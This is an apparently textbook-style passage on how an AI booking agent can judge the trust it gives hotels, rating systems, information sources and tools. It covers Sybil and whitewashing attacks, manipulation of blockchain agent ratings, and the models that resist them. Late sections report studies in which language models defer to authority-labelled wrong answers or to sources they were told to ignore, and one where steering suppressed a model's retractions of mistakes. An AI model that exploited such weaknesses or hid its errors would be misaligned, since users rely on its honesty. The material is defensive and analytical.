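The booking agent can also limit how much the hotel could steal at once, and it can set this limit without judging the hotel's intentions. Suppose the firm saves €15 on each honest stay compared with the next-best hotel. Under the first rule in this chapter, with equal weights and a forgetting factor of 0.9, a dishonest owner has to provide at least ten honest stays between thefts, which saves the firm at least €150. If the firm never has more than €150 at risk, it ends a full cycle no worse off than if it had used the next-best hotel, even if the owner steals as often as the rule allows.

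A failure weight of 3 raises the minimum to 18 honest stays, so the firm could then risk up to €270 on the same terms. Harsher scoring therefore complements a limit on exposure, because the scoring determines how often a cheat can steal and the limit determines how much it can take each time. If good conduct costs the owner €20 a stay, a €150 limit also removes the motive to cheat, because ten honest stays cost €200.

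The limit has to apply to the total the hotel could take before the agent learns of the first theft. In Kerr and Cohen's market, buyers waited 14 days to find out whether they had been cheated, long enough for a seller to cheat many of them. An agent that allows €150 per booking but has ten bookings open at once has €1,500 at risk.

If the limit rises with trust, a patient cheat can once again wait until it is high enough to make cheating worthwhile. One safeguard is to keep the limit below what the firm has saved through the hotel so far. After 40 good stays the firm has saved €600, so losing a €420 prepayment would still leave it €180 ahead. But past savings don't make a new prepayment worth the risk, so each one should still pass Coleman's test by itself.

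An honest hotel that needs a €5,000 prepayment to reserve rooms for a conference will also lose the booking, unless it can offer a deposit or accept payment in stages. The method works only for losses that the agent can divide into small amounts. The agent can prepay for one night instead of three, but if it reveals a third of a passport number, it can't expect to limit the loss to a third.

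## What if identities are cheap and witnesses can be faked?

A permanent record of a theft protects the booking agent only if the thief keeps its name. If registering a new hotel agent takes a minute, a dishonest owner can drop the old name and return with a clean record, which is called *whitewashing*. The owner can also vouch for the new name through *Sybil identities*, many fake guests that one party secretly runs. Software makes both tricks cheaper because a program can open accounts and write reviews at almost no cost.

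### Why newcomers pay for other people's cheating

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) retells the story of a woman who invented an eating disorder and an abusive boyfriend to gain sympathy in an online support group. When the members found out and banished her, she appeared in other groups with new stories.

To see how much cooperation can survive in such conditions, they modelled a large population that plays the Prisoner's Dilemma in random pairs. Mutual cooperation gives each player 1 point and mutual defection gives 0. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 2, and the cooperator loses 1. After each round, newcomers replace a fixed share of the players. Everyone can look up the full record of every name, but players can freely take new names.

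If names were permanent, players could cooperate with strangers and punish only those who had defected in the previous round, and nobody would gain by defecting. If players can change names freely, one can defect, take a new name and have others cooperate with it as a stranger. The players could threaten to stop cooperating forever if anyone defects, but then a single accidental defection would end all cooperation.

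A rule that Friedman and Resnick call "paying your dues" still works when players can change names. Newcomers cooperate with established players, who defect against them part of the time (about 58% if a tenth of the players leave each round). A newcomer that follows the rule for one round then counts as established. A player that changes names has to go through another round as a newcomer, which is just enough to make defecting and starting again pointless.

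Friedman and Resnick proved that when the population is large and players occasionally make mistakes, no equilibrium can have an average score much above 1 − α/(2 − α), where α is the share of players who leave each round. When α is a tenth, that limit is about 0.95. Established players must do better than newcomers, or somebody would defect and start again under a new identity. The least wasteful way to create that gap is to transfer value from newcomers to established players, so that what newcomers lose still benefits someone. Real markets have similar customs. New sellers on eBay may have to accept lower prices, and in online trading of game cards, the person without a reputation had to send the cards first.

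For example, suppose a hotel can gain €50 by overcharging once and then changing its name. The booking agent demands a €10 discount per stay from hotels it does not know, so a good reputation is worth €10 per stay. The discount must last at least five stays to cancel the €50 gain, and longer if the hotel might not get another booking. If there is a 90% chance of another stay after each one, including the overcharged stay, the discount must last eight stays to cost the hotel at least €50 on average. If the chance is 80%, even a permanent discount costs the hotel only €40 on average, so the agent has to demand a larger discount or limit how much a hotel can overcharge.

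### A floor under every punishment

A party that can easily change its name will do so rather than accept worse treatment than a newcomer gets, so an agent cannot enforce a harsher punishment than treating it as a newcomer. For example, the Beta formula gives an unknown hotel a score of 0.5 and a hotel with three failures and no successes 0.2. A cheat with a score of 0.2 would return under a new name and get 0.5. The hotels that stay at 0.2 are those that cannot easily change their names, or honest ones that had bad luck and never thought of doing so.

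A hotel's software agent can escape a bad record by taking a new name, but most hotels cannot do so completely because they have a building, a street address and a bank account. The booking agent should therefore attach its record of a hotel to whatever is hardest to replace, such as the address or the account that receives the money, rather than to the name of the hotel's agent.

In *The Evolution of Cooperation under Cheap Pseudonyms*, Feldman and Chuang (2005) calculated how much a new name must cost to deter whitewashing. A whitewasher that always defects and changes its name after each round gets 5 points a round against a tit-for-tat player, while two tit-for-tat players get 3 each. If the chance of another round is w, whitewashing is no longer worthwhile when a new name costs more than (5 − 3)/w, or about 2.2 points when w is 0.9. If a new name costs more than 4 points, even a player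 that always defects does better to keep its bad name and get 1 point a round.

If new identities are free, the only defence is to distrust strangers. In a second model, Feldman and Chuang let players see one another's records and choose whether to help. Players who withheld help from those with bad records could outlast whitewashers only if they also helped strangers less than half the time. Once the whitewashers were gone, this caution reduced how much honest players gained from one another.

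A €50 entry fee can replace the dues. It deters the €50 fraud just as effectively as five discounted stays would, and the market can then treat newcomers normally. But a guesthouse owner who expects to earn only €40 from the market will not pay the fee, while a rich cheat may hardly notice it. Friedman and Resnick show that the best fee often keeps out some honest players and still fails to deter the wealthiest cheats.

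### Inventing witnesses

The usual protection against bad witnesses is to check how accurate their earlier reports were, as TRAVOS does, but a newly invented witness has no earlier reports. When TRAVOS uses five brackets, it gives such a witness an accuracy of 0.2. A report of 20 perfect stays from that witness then counts as about 0.9 good stays and 0.3 bad ones. One fake has little effect, but a hundred like it would raise trust in an unknown hotel from 0.5 to about 0.74.

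In *The Sybil Attack*, Douceur (2002) asked whether an agent could tell fake identities from real ones without a central authority to certify them. The agent can test identities itself or accept the word of those it has already tested. The test must be a task that one party could not do for several identities at once, such as solving a hard puzzle within a minute.

Douceur proved that an attacker can get fake identities past both computing tests and vouching. An attacker with 1,000 times the computing power of the weakest honest party can pass the test under 1,000 names. If the agent tests identities one after another, the attacker can reuse the same computer to pass under any number of names. If the agent accepts anyone for whom five accepted identities vouch, an attacker that gets five identities accepted can vouch for an unlimited number of others. If 100 honest parties test newcomers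 at different times and five vouchers are enough, even an attacker with the weakest computer can show a different name to each group of five and get 20 names accepted.

These attacks fail only if everyone has nearly the same resources, everyone tests all identities at the same moment, and the number of vouchers required exceeds the number of dishonest parties. Douceur concluded that no large open system could meet these conditions.

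### How EigenTrust spreads trust

An agent may not need to identify every fake if the fakes have little influence on the score. Sepandar Kamvar, Mario Schlosser and Hector Garcia-Molina published an influential attempt at this in 2003. Their method, EigenTrust, scores members of a file-sharing network in four steps:

1. Each party subtracts its bad dealings with every other party from its good ones and replaces negative results with zero.
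2. It divides these numbers by their total, so that its ratings add up to 1. Claiming thousands of good dealings therefore gives it no extra influence.
3. All parties start with some trust. In each round, every party passes its trust to the others in proportion to its ratings of them.
4. In each round, a fixed share of all trust goes back to a few *pre-trusted* parties that the designers chose in advance. The rounds continue until the scores settle.

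Suppose a pre-trusted firm gives 90% of its rating to an honest hotel and 10% to a cheat, and both rate only the firm. If 20% of all trust goes back to the firm in each round, the scores settle at 0.56 for the firm, 0.40 for the hotel and 0.04 for the cheat.

The cheat now invents a guest, and the two rate only each other. Without the fourth step, trust would keep flowing from the firm to this pair and never come back, until the pair had all of it. With the fourth step, the guest ends up with 0.08 and the cheat with 0.10, more than double the cheat's score before it invented the guest. Adding more fake guests doesn't help, because the group's total stays at about 0.19.

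Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) note in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* that EigenTrust relies on its pre-trusted agents. If one of several is dishonest, part of the trust that returns to them in every round goes straight to the attacker. The founders of a file-sharing network might agree on a few members to trust, but rival hotels and travel firms would find it much harder to agree.

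### Why no neutral score is safe

Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that no *symmetric* reputation function is Sybil-proof, apart from useless ones such as one that gives everybody the same score. A function is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of ratings and gives no party a special role. An average star rating is symmetric, and so is EigenTrust without its pre-trusted parties.

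In the proof, a cheat copies the whole market. Suppose the best hotel in Lisbon scores higher than the cheat. The cheat invents a twin for every hotel and every guest, and has the twins rate one another exactly as the originals do. The best hotel and its twin now have the same pattern of ratings, so a symmetric function must give them the same score. The cheat can then take bookings under the twin's name.

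This argument doesn't apply to an agent that computes scores from its own viewpoint. The booking agent knows that its own experience is real, and the copied market contains no ratings from the agent or from anyone it has dealt with. It could, for instance, score a hotel by multiplying the ratings along the best chain from itself to the hotel. If it rates a partner firm 0.9 and the firm rates a hotel 0.8, the hotel gets 0.72. Any chain to a cheat's fake identities must first pass through an honest party's rating of someone in the cheat's group. Each later link multiplies the score by at most 1, so the fakes cannot raise it.

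Scoring from a special viewpoint isn't enough by itself. EigenTrust with pre-trusted parties does this, but a fake guest still raised the cheat's score because EigenTrust adds up trust that circulates between the cheat and the fake guest. Personal scores also have drawbacks. Two honest agents can reach different scores for the same hotel, and an agent with no past dealings and no partners has no basis for scoring anyone.

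### Ratings of AI agents on public blockchains

ERC-8004, a standard for registering and rating AI agents on blockchains, went live on Ethereum in January 2026. Anyone can register an agent, and any account can rate it except those of its owner and authorised operators. Because a new identity costs almost nothing, an owner can get around that ban by opening another account.

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration and rating on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base up to 13 May 2026, covering 173,473 agents and about 155,000 ratings. Only 3% of agents on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid registration file that listed a service. The researchers then recalculated the scores without reviewers who seemed to belong to coordinated groups.

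| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of pushing an agent's average to 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The cost is so low because the median agent needed only one more rating of 100 to reach an average of 90. Ruining a competitor's score is just as cheap, since the registry accepts almost any number as a rating. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero. On Base, the median agent with traceable income had received $0.70 in payments, 259 times the cost of manipulating its score.

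The standard warns against averaging everyone's ratings and is designed for users to choose which reviewers to count. But Xiong and colleagues point out that the services meant to assess reviewers do not exist yet. Users have little other evidence for judging the ratings, because at least 98.7% of those on each chain included neither proof of payment nor a link to a task.

### Does a shared funder prove common control?

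To find coordinated reviewers, Xiong and colleagues traced who had first sent each reviewer's account the currency it needed for fees. They grouped accounts whose first funding came from the same source, directly or through other accounts. Someone who runs 50 fake reviewers has to fund them all, and the easiest way is from one account.

However, unrelated people can also share a first funder. A cryptocurrency exchange, for example, may send coins to thousands of customers from the same account. The rule excludes funders that are smart contracts (programs on the blockchain), but exchanges often pay out from ordinary accounts. A company that sets up accounts for its customers could link them in the same way.

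Some of the results are consistent with flagged reviewers being genuine customers who happened to share a funder. On Base, flagged reviewers wrote 92.6% of the 770 ratings that cited a payment, the same share as among ratings with no evidence. Xiong and colleagues conclude that a cited payment means little because nobody checks it. But 669 of the 770 ratings included a code that matched a real payment. Some of these reviewers may have been real customers, though they may also have paid agents they controlled or copied other people's codes.

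On BNB Smart Chain and Base, the flagged reviewers had typically given lower scores than other reviewers, so the flagged ratings were not all self-promotion either. Among agents that kept some ratings after the removal, the median score rose by 9.1 points on BNB Smart Chain and by 0.2 on Base, but fell by 11 on Ethereum.

In some cases, the reviewers' behaviour is stronger evidence. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with a common funder wrote 21,863 ratings, about 74% of the chain's total, and nearly three-quarters of those 21,863 were exactly 70. On Base, one operator funded 80 accounts through a smart contract. Each account gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the accounts never acted again. The funder rule on its own would miss this group because it ignores contracts.

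A shared funder is therefore a reason for suspicion, and the range of 59 to 91% is better read as the share of reviewers whose independence is in doubt, not the share proven fake. An agent can act on that doubt without establishing which reviewers are fake. Xiong and colleagues recommend limiting the influence of each funder or group of accounts, so that 20 reviewers with one funder count for little more than one. Under this rule, genuine reviewers who funded their accounts through the same large exchange would lose most of their influence, and a careful attacker could avoid the limit by funding every account from a different place.

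### Limiting what all the fakes can take together

By October 2026, when *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) appeared, blockchain registries listed more than 550,000 AI agents. The paper uses the observer's viewpoint to limit payments rather than to calculate a score. It treats trust between two parties as a capacity, measured in money. A payment goes through only if one or more chains of these capacities can together carry the full amount from the buyer to the seller.

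Suppose the booking agent extends €100 of trust to a partner firm, and the firm extends €60 to a hotel. The agent can then pay the hotel up to €60. The system reserves that amount on both links until the agent reports how the stay went. After a good report, it releases the €60 and creates a direct link of €60 from the agent to the hotel. After a neutral report, or none by the deadline, it only releases the €60. After a bad report, it permanently removes the €60 from both links, so the agent's trust in the firm falls to €40.

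Every chain from an honest buyer to a dishonest seller must include a link that an honest party extended to a dishonest one. If there are two such links, each with a capacity of 10, honest buyers can have at most 20 at risk at any moment, however many fake identities the cheat creates. Links of 1,000 between those identities don't raise the limit, because payments still have to pass through the two links of 10.

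A new seller with no links can pay a non-refundable fee to get an equal amount of capacity from a *TrustRoot*, one of a few parties the system assumes to be honest. This is an entry fee like Friedman and Resnick's, except that its size sets how much the newcomer can initially receive, so a cheat that pays €50 to join and then steals €50 gains nothing.

Dishonest buyers could also attack by reporting honest sellers as frauds to destroy the capacity that others rely on. With AgentValve, they have to spend money to do this, because they can get capacity towards honest parties only by buying from them. The maximum chain length limits the damage. If chains can have at most six links, each euro that dishonest buyers have paid to honest parties can destroy at most €5 of capacity between honest parties.

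In the tests, the amount at risk stayed at the limit with up to 10,000 fake identities. Two simpler rules, which based payment limits on total good reports or total sales, allowed 10,000 times as much. The researchers had set all three rules to the same limit for one identity and given every fake the same apparent record, so this result confirms that the program follows the mathematics but doesn't predict losses in a real market.

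The guarantee also covers only what honest buyers can lose at one moment, not what they lose over time. Every good report adds capacity, so a patient cheat can still build trust under one name and then betray it. A cheat that starts with a link of €10 and honours five payments of €10 can then steal €60. Buyers must also notice a fraud before the deadline, or the capacity comes back and the cheat can use it again. A dishonest TrustRoot can also give capacity to cheats.

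Honest parties also face failed payments and approval costs. Zhang and colleagues built a trust network from Ethereum transactions between January and August 2026, with 1,055 parties and 1,628 links. Of 100 sample payments, 44 were impossible because the network did not have enough capacity between buyer and seller. Fifty went through when each payment could use up to eight chains of up to ten links, but only 13 did with a single chain of at most two links. In a much denser artificial network of 8,192 parties, 99% of payments went through with two chains of up to ten links. A common payment costs about $0.04 to $0.21 to approve, which is trivial for a hotel bill but a lot for an agent that sells its services for a few cents.

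### What a verified identity establishes

Douceur's result suggests that only a central authority can reliably stop Sybil identities. In 2025, security researchers proposed the Agent Name Service as a way to verify AI agents. This directory, modelled on the internet's domain name system, ties each agent's name to a digital certificate. The booking agent can use the certificate to confirm that a message came from whoever holds the key to the hotel agent's name. If the issuer also checked the owner's legal identity, the firm knows whom to sue.

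The certificate doesn't show that the hotel is honest or good at its job. It also doesn't reveal a takeover, because an attacker in control of the hotel's agent can sign messages with the real key. ERC-8004 identities are transferable, so a cheat can buy a name with a good record that someone else earned. The booking agent should therefore treat a sale as a possible change of party.

For Sybil attacks, the most important problem is that verifying a name does not establish that its owner has only one. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur gave no method for ensuring that each owner has a single identity. In practice, somebody has to check each applicant by hand or in person, which is slow and expensive, and the authority also has to find and cancel lost or stolen identities. For AI agents, the limit would have to apply to owners, since one company may have good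 reasons to run thousands of agents, but a determined owner could still set up several companies.

A market can limit each owner to one identity and still protect privacy. Friedman and Resnick describe "once-in-a-lifetime" identifiers, which an intermediary issues to each person only once per market. The applicant chooses a pseudonym and seals it in an envelope with a sheet of carbon paper. The intermediary checks who the applicant is, signs the outside, and returns the envelope unopened. The carbon paper copies the signature onto the pseudonym inside. Cryptography can do the same with digital messages. Other traders can then see that the pseudonym is its owner's only one in that market, and the intermediary doesn't know whose it is, as long as the owner waits a while before using it.

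A weaker check still helps if it makes identities more expensive. In the €50 fraud example, if a new name costs €10, the period of poor treatment can be four stays instead of five. If a new name requires a new company and bank account that cost €200, the agent can treat newcomers like everybody else on small bookings, but not on a €5,000 prepayment.

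## How should trust in information sources and tools be revised?

The booking agent can detect an overcharge by comparing the hotel's bill with the agreed rate, but it often has nothing to compare with what a source tells it. Suppose a travel blog reports construction next to the Lisbon hotel. If the agent believes the blog and books elsewhere, the traveller never sees the site, and the agent never learns whether the report was true. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) lists other reasons people seldom find out whether advice was right: the results may come late, depend on many other things, or never come at all. The agent therefore has to judge the report and the blog together, each partly by what it thinks of the other.

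### Revising the claim and the source together

Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proposed a simple model of source reliability in 2003. In their model, a reliable source always reports the truth, while an unreliable source asserts the claim with a fixed probability, usually a half, whether or not the claim is true. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) compares this model with its main rival.

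Suppose the agent thought there was a 0.2 chance of building work and a 0.7 chance that the blog was reliable. The table gives the probability of each combination together with the blog's report.

| | Builders at work | No builders |
|---|---|---|
| **Blog reliable** | 0.7 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.14 | 0.7 × 0.8 × 0 = 0 |
| **Blog unreliable** | 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.03 | 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.12 |

These add up to 0.29. The probability of building work is now (0.14 + 0.03)/0.29, or about 0.59, and the probability that the blog is reliable is 0.14/0.29, or about 0.48. After one report, the agent believes the claim more and trusts the blog less. If the traveller later sees the builders, only the left-hand column remains, and trust in the blog rises to 0.14/0.17, or about 0.82.

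If there are no builders, trust drops to zero, because a reliable source in this model never makes a mistake. That is too harsh for real blogs. If reliable blogs got 5% of such reports wrong, trust would drop to about 0.19.

The report lowered trust because the agent gave building work a probability of 0.2, lower than the 0.5 probability that an unreliable blog would assert it. A more specific claim can raise trust instead. If an unreliable blog would make the claim only 5% of the time, the same report would raise belief to 0.92 and trust to 0.90. But a liar can also add convincing details, so detail is good evidence only against carelessness. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch tested how people revise their beliefs about claims and sources, and their results support the Bovens–Hartmann model.

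### When distrust confirms itself

The drop in trust from 0.7 to 0.48 is based entirely on the agent's own earlier opinion. Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018), in *How good is your evidence and how would you know?*, call this expectation-based updating. In outcome-based updating, the agent revises its trust after learning whether the source was right. An agent that relies on its expectations can end up distrusting whatever contradicts it.

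The effect is clearest in the rival model, which Olsson (2020) defends in *Why Bayesian Agents Polarize*. In this model, a source's reliability can be anything from 0 (always wrong) to 1 (always right), and the agent assigns probabilities across that range. If the agent expects the source to be right less than half the time, it treats a report as evidence that the reported claim is false.

Suppose an agent thinks there is a 5% chance of building work and expects the blog to be right two-thirds of the time, which is the starting trust in Merdes and colleagues' simulations. The blog then reports builders on four separate days. The table compares two ways of applying the model. In the first, the agent updates its belief and trust after each report and keeps only the two results. In the second, it recalculates both from scratch using all the reports so far.

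| Reports so far | Belief, one report at a time | Trust, one report at a time | Belief, all reports together | Trust, all reports together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.67 | 5% | 0.67 |
| 1 | 9.5% | 0.52 | 9.5% | 0.52 |
| 2 | 10.4% | 0.43 | 13.6% | 0.45 |
| 3 | 8.1% | 0.37 | 17.4% | 0.42 |
| 4 | 4.9% | 0.31 | 20.8% | 0.40 |

After two reports, the agent that processes them one at a time expects the blog to be wrong more often than right, so each further report makes it surer that there are no builders. The other agent also loses trust in the blog, but its belief that there are builders keeps rising. It still takes into account that four matching reports fit either an accurate blog with builders next door or a very inaccurate one without them. The first agent loses that connection because it carries forward belief and trust as two separate numbers.

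Merdes and colleagues accept that working from all the reports is the correct Bayesian method, but they don't think it solves the problem. The agent has to keep every report, and its verdict on the claim still depends on how much it trusted the source at the start. Keeping every report is at least easier for a program than for a person.

In their simulations, agents received ten reports each and revised belief and trust after each one. They were hardly more accurate than agents that always assumed every source was right 66% of the time. Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2024), in *Knowledge through social networks*, then simulated groups of 30 to 90 agents. They counted a group as polarised if some members became almost certain that a claim was true and others almost certain that it was false. Among agents that did not communicate, groups with fixed trust never polarised, but groups whose members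 judged sources by their own beliefs sometimes did. Communication made polarisation more common, especially in large groups. Von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn (2019), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust*, had earlier found slightly more favourable results for revising trust. Communicating agents that revised their trust approached the truth faster at first, but agents with fixed trust overtook them when the evidence was only 66% reliable.

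Olsson replies that polarisation can be rational. In his example, Mary thinks a claim is 75% likely, John thinks it is 25% likely, and both expect a source to be right about half the time. As the source repeats the claim, they become almost certain of opposite conclusions, although both follow Bayes' rule. Pallavicini, Hallsson and Kappel (2018) had objected that such agents are not fully rational, because disagreement ought to make them doubt their own investigations as well. Olsson answers that groups also polarise when nobody investigates, so a failure to doubt one's own investigations can't be the cause.

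He adds that average belief in the truth can rise even as people polarise. If a claim is true, and John's belief in it falls from 10% to 0% while Mary's rises from 75% to 100%, their average belief rises from 42.5% to 50%. But their average squared error, the measure Merdes and colleagues use, also rises, from 0.44 to 0.50, because John is now certain of something false. Squared error seems the better guide for an agent that has to act on its beliefs, since an agent that is certain of something false has no reason to hedge.

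A booking agent can avoid the worst of this by never treating a source's report as evidence for the opposite just because the source has disagreed with the agent. It would then fail to recognise a source that always lies, but this is a small drawback. In Merdes and colleagues' simulations, agents that began with some trust failed to recognise such a source anyway, unless they already knew how often claims of that kind were true. The agent should also record "contradicted me" separately from "proved wrong", and sometimes make the effort to check a source it distrusts. Here, a call to the hotel's front desk would be enough.

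### Ten copies of one report

A second source can raise confidence in both the claim and the first source if it is independent. Suppose another blog, also with a 0.7 probability of being reliable, reports the builders from its own visit. In the Bovens–Hartmann model, belief in the builders rises from 0.59 to 0.89, and trust in the first blog recovers from 0.48 to 0.73. If the second blog copied the first, neither number should change. Ten copies should not change them either, but an agent that treated ten matching reports as independent would be more than 99.999% sure of the builders.

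Shared mistakes are the best sign of copying. Two sites that list the hotel's correct address may each have looked it up independently, but two that list the same wrong telephone number probably have a common origin. Sites whose text comes from the same language model can also share mistakes without copying from each other.

*Truth-discovery algorithms* estimate which sources and claims to believe when many sources disagree. One of the first was TruthFinder, which Xiaoxin Yin, Jiawei Han and Philip Yu published in 2007. A simple truth-discovery algorithm starts by giving every source equal weight and picks the best-supported answer to each question. It then rates each source by how often it gave the chosen answers, picks the answers again using those ratings as weights, and repeats until nothing changes.

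For example, suppose three independent sites disagree about whether a hotel has a lift. One site is right 95% of the time and says no, while the other two are each right 70% of the time and say yes. The first site's accuracy gives odds of 19 to 1 for "no", and the other two together give odds of (0.7/0.3)², or about 5.4 to 1, for "yes", so "no" is the better answer. If four such sites said yes, the algorithm would calculate their combined odds as about 30 to 1 and choose "yes", even if three of them had copied the fourth. It would then count "yes" as correct, raise its rating of the copies and lower its rating of the accurate site. It has the same weakness as the sceptical agent, because it measures accuracy by agreement. Later algorithms check for copying before they count votes.

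### Corrections and retractions

Suppose the blog now posts a correction saying the builders are next to a different hotel. In the Bovens–Hartmann model, a source that contradicts itself can't be reliable, so trust drops to zero. That would be a bad rule for an agent, because every real source makes mistakes and the better ones correct them.

For example, suppose two blogs each publish 100 reports and get five wrong. The first corrects four of its mistakes and the second corrects none. The agent finds a fifth of uncorrected mistakes by itself, so it knows of about four mistakes by the first blog and one by the second. If it only counts known mistakes, it will prefer the second blog, even though that blog has left five false reports uncorrected and the first has left one.

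Penalising corrections also gives sources a reason to hide their mistakes. If the agent finds one in five hidden mistakes, and lowers trust equally for hidden and admitted ones, a source that hides a mistake loses on average a fifth as much trust as one that admits it. To make admitting the better choice, the agent has to lower trust more than five times as much for a hidden mistake as for an admitted one. The simplest way to do that is to lower trust very little for a prompt, clear correction.

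A source that corrects its errors should sometimes still lose trust. A blog that has to correct half its reports is careless, even if it is open about its mistakes. A correction made only after someone else has exposed the mistake shows little about candour, and changing a page without notice is closer to concealment. Some sites might also publish exciting falsehoods for the traffic and correct them once nobody is reading. The agent can account for this by recording how long each false report stood and who found the mistake.

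When a source corrects a claim, the agent should also undo whatever depended on the original claim. If it moved the traveller to another hotel because the blog reported builders at the first one, it needs to remember that reason so that it can reconsider the booking.

A source that is a language model may leave a mistake uncorrected because it failed to detect the mistake, not because it is concealing it. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) reports that whether a model retracts a wrong answer depends on whether its internal activity represents the answer as correct. Pushing that activity towards "correct" suppressed retractions, and pushing it the other way strongly promoted them.

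### Do language models discount unreliable sources?

Models trust the more accurate source more when they are given a clear record. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, Guan (2026) gave six models a log of river forecasts by two fictional villagers, along with the true outcomes. One villager had been right in 18 weeks out of 20 and the other in 10. Each model then rated how likely a new forecast was to be true, once with each villager endorsing it. If the forecast were otherwise equally likely to be true or false, the Beta formula would give 0.86 and 0.50, a gap of 36 points. The models' gaps were 41 points for Qwen3.5-27B, 38 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, about 30 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3, 19 for GPT-5 and 15.5 for Llama 3.3 70B.

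Five of the models also applied the record to other village events, such as the cause of a fever, with gaps of 18 to 30 points. For Llama, the gap shrank to 3 points. Being right about rivers is weak evidence of being right about fevers, so the five models may have given the record too much weight.

Models do worse when they have to work out who has been right. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) gave small models five past questions with the answers of two other agents, one always right and one always wrong. After training the models on such problems, they swapped the two agents' roles. A model that relied on the record would have accepted the formerly accurate agent's wrong answers. But when the agents showed their reasoning, Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy on maths problems fell only from 86.5% to 81.1%, so the model was mostly judging the current answers.

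That worked well in this test, but when both agents were wrong, the model had little else to rely on and its accuracy dropped to 48.7%. Separating the two judgments helped. An untrained version's accuracy rose from 56.7% to 67.6% when it assessed the agents from the record alone before seeing the new question.

Models hardly distinguish good sources from bad when the sources are real websites and the models are given no track record for them. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, told them that a named news site had given a different answer, and asked again. Across nearly 670,000 trials, the correlation between how far a model changed its answer and how reliable the site was averaged 0.03, where 0 means no relation. The correlation with the site's popularity was 0.07. Larger and newer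 models did no better, though the newest model tested was GPT-5.

Lack of knowledge explains only part of this. When Ashkinaze and colleagues asked the models to rate each site first, the ratings correlated at 0.41 with independent ratings. But the correlation between how far the models moved and the sites' actual reliability rose only to 0.09. Like the negotiators who identified the saboteur, the models did not fully use what they knew.

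Telling a model how reliable a source is affects some models more than others. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) attributed wrong answers to sources described as right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. Gemma followed them in 1.3%, 8.8% and 58.6% of cases, respectively, and Claude in 2.6%, 2.1% and 20.3%, while GPT-5.4's rate changed little. Following a source more when it is described as 90% reliable is sensible, since the model has no way to detect that this particular answer is wrong.

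On questions with four options, a source with 25% accuracy is no better than chance, and one with 0% accuracy should push a model away from its answer. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) tested very small models on such questions in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*. Qwen and Gemma moved substantially towards the suggested answer at both accuracy levels. They still moved towards it, though less, when the prompt attributed the suggestion to someone malicious.

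Labels that sound official have an especially strong effect on models. In *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026), a note attributing a wrong answer to "the verified source" made seven of eight models abandon 45 to 88% of their correct trivia answers. Telling a model to ignore a source does not reliably work. In one comparison in *The SMeL Test* (2025), models summarised a Reuters article presented alongside an unknown source they were told to disregard. The unknown source still influenced 24 to 43% of the summaries by three of the models.

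None of these experiments quite reproduces a source misleading and harming an agent, since the models mostly read about a source's failures instead of experiencing them. They still suggest giving an agent a log of what each source claimed and what turned out to be true, rather than a warning. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026) also suggests this. Warning one model that reports were not always accurate lowered its trust only from 0.83 to 0.77. When the researchers revealed the truth after each round, the reliability it assigned to its reporters rose from 0.51 to 0.76 as the record grew.

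### Four ways a tool can fail

Tools are easier to check than most sources because the agent can call them again at any time. What the agent can infer from a tool's failures depends on their pattern.

Suppose the fare tool gives a wrong price at random in 2% of calls. Two calls in a row will both be wrong only once in 2,500 times, so calling twice is an easy remedy, and the agent need hardly change its trust in the tool. An outage is more disruptive, but it is little evidence about whether the tool's prices are right when it works. The agent should keep separate records of how often the tool answers and how often its answers are right, and use a circuit breaker to handle outages.

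Gradual drift is harder to see. If the tool's stored prices slowly go out of date, every fare may be only €6 too low, which is within the €10 difference the agent tolerates. The agent can detect this by recording the direction of each error as well as its size. If errors were equally likely in both directions, ten low errors in a row would happen by chance about one time in a thousand.

A silent change to a tool is the most dangerous kind because every call still succeeds. Suppose an update makes the "price" field show the cost per night instead of the cost of the whole stay. The tool now returns €140 for the Lisbon hotel instead of €420, and both prices are plausible. Repeating the call gives the same wrong answer, and the tool's long record of good results makes the agent slow to suspect it.

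### A record belongs to a version

After 2,000 correct calls and no wrong ones, the Beta formula puts trust in the old version of the fare tool above 0.999. The new version has the same makers and probably most of the same code, but none of those calls tested it, so the agent should carry over only some of that trust.

The results of earlier updates are the best guide to how much of the old record to keep. If one of the tool's last 20 updates broke something the agent uses, the Beta formula gives a 2/22 (about 9%) chance that the next one will too. The 2,000 good calls between updates don't reduce that figure.

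Test queries with known answers can help show whether a tool still has a fault. If the fault would affect 30% of queries, the chance that ten tests all miss it is about 3%, and passing them cuts a 9% risk that the fault remains to about 0.3%. If it would affect only one query in a hundred, ten tests would usually miss it, and passing them would leave the risk at about 8%. The tests should therefore cover the cases that matter most to the firm, such as stays of several nights and fares in foreign currencies. Because real fares change constantly, the agent should compare them with the airline's own site at the same moment, or test things that shouldn't change, such as whether a three-night stay costs about as much as the three nights priced separately. If the provider might cheat, the tests should also look like ordinary queries.

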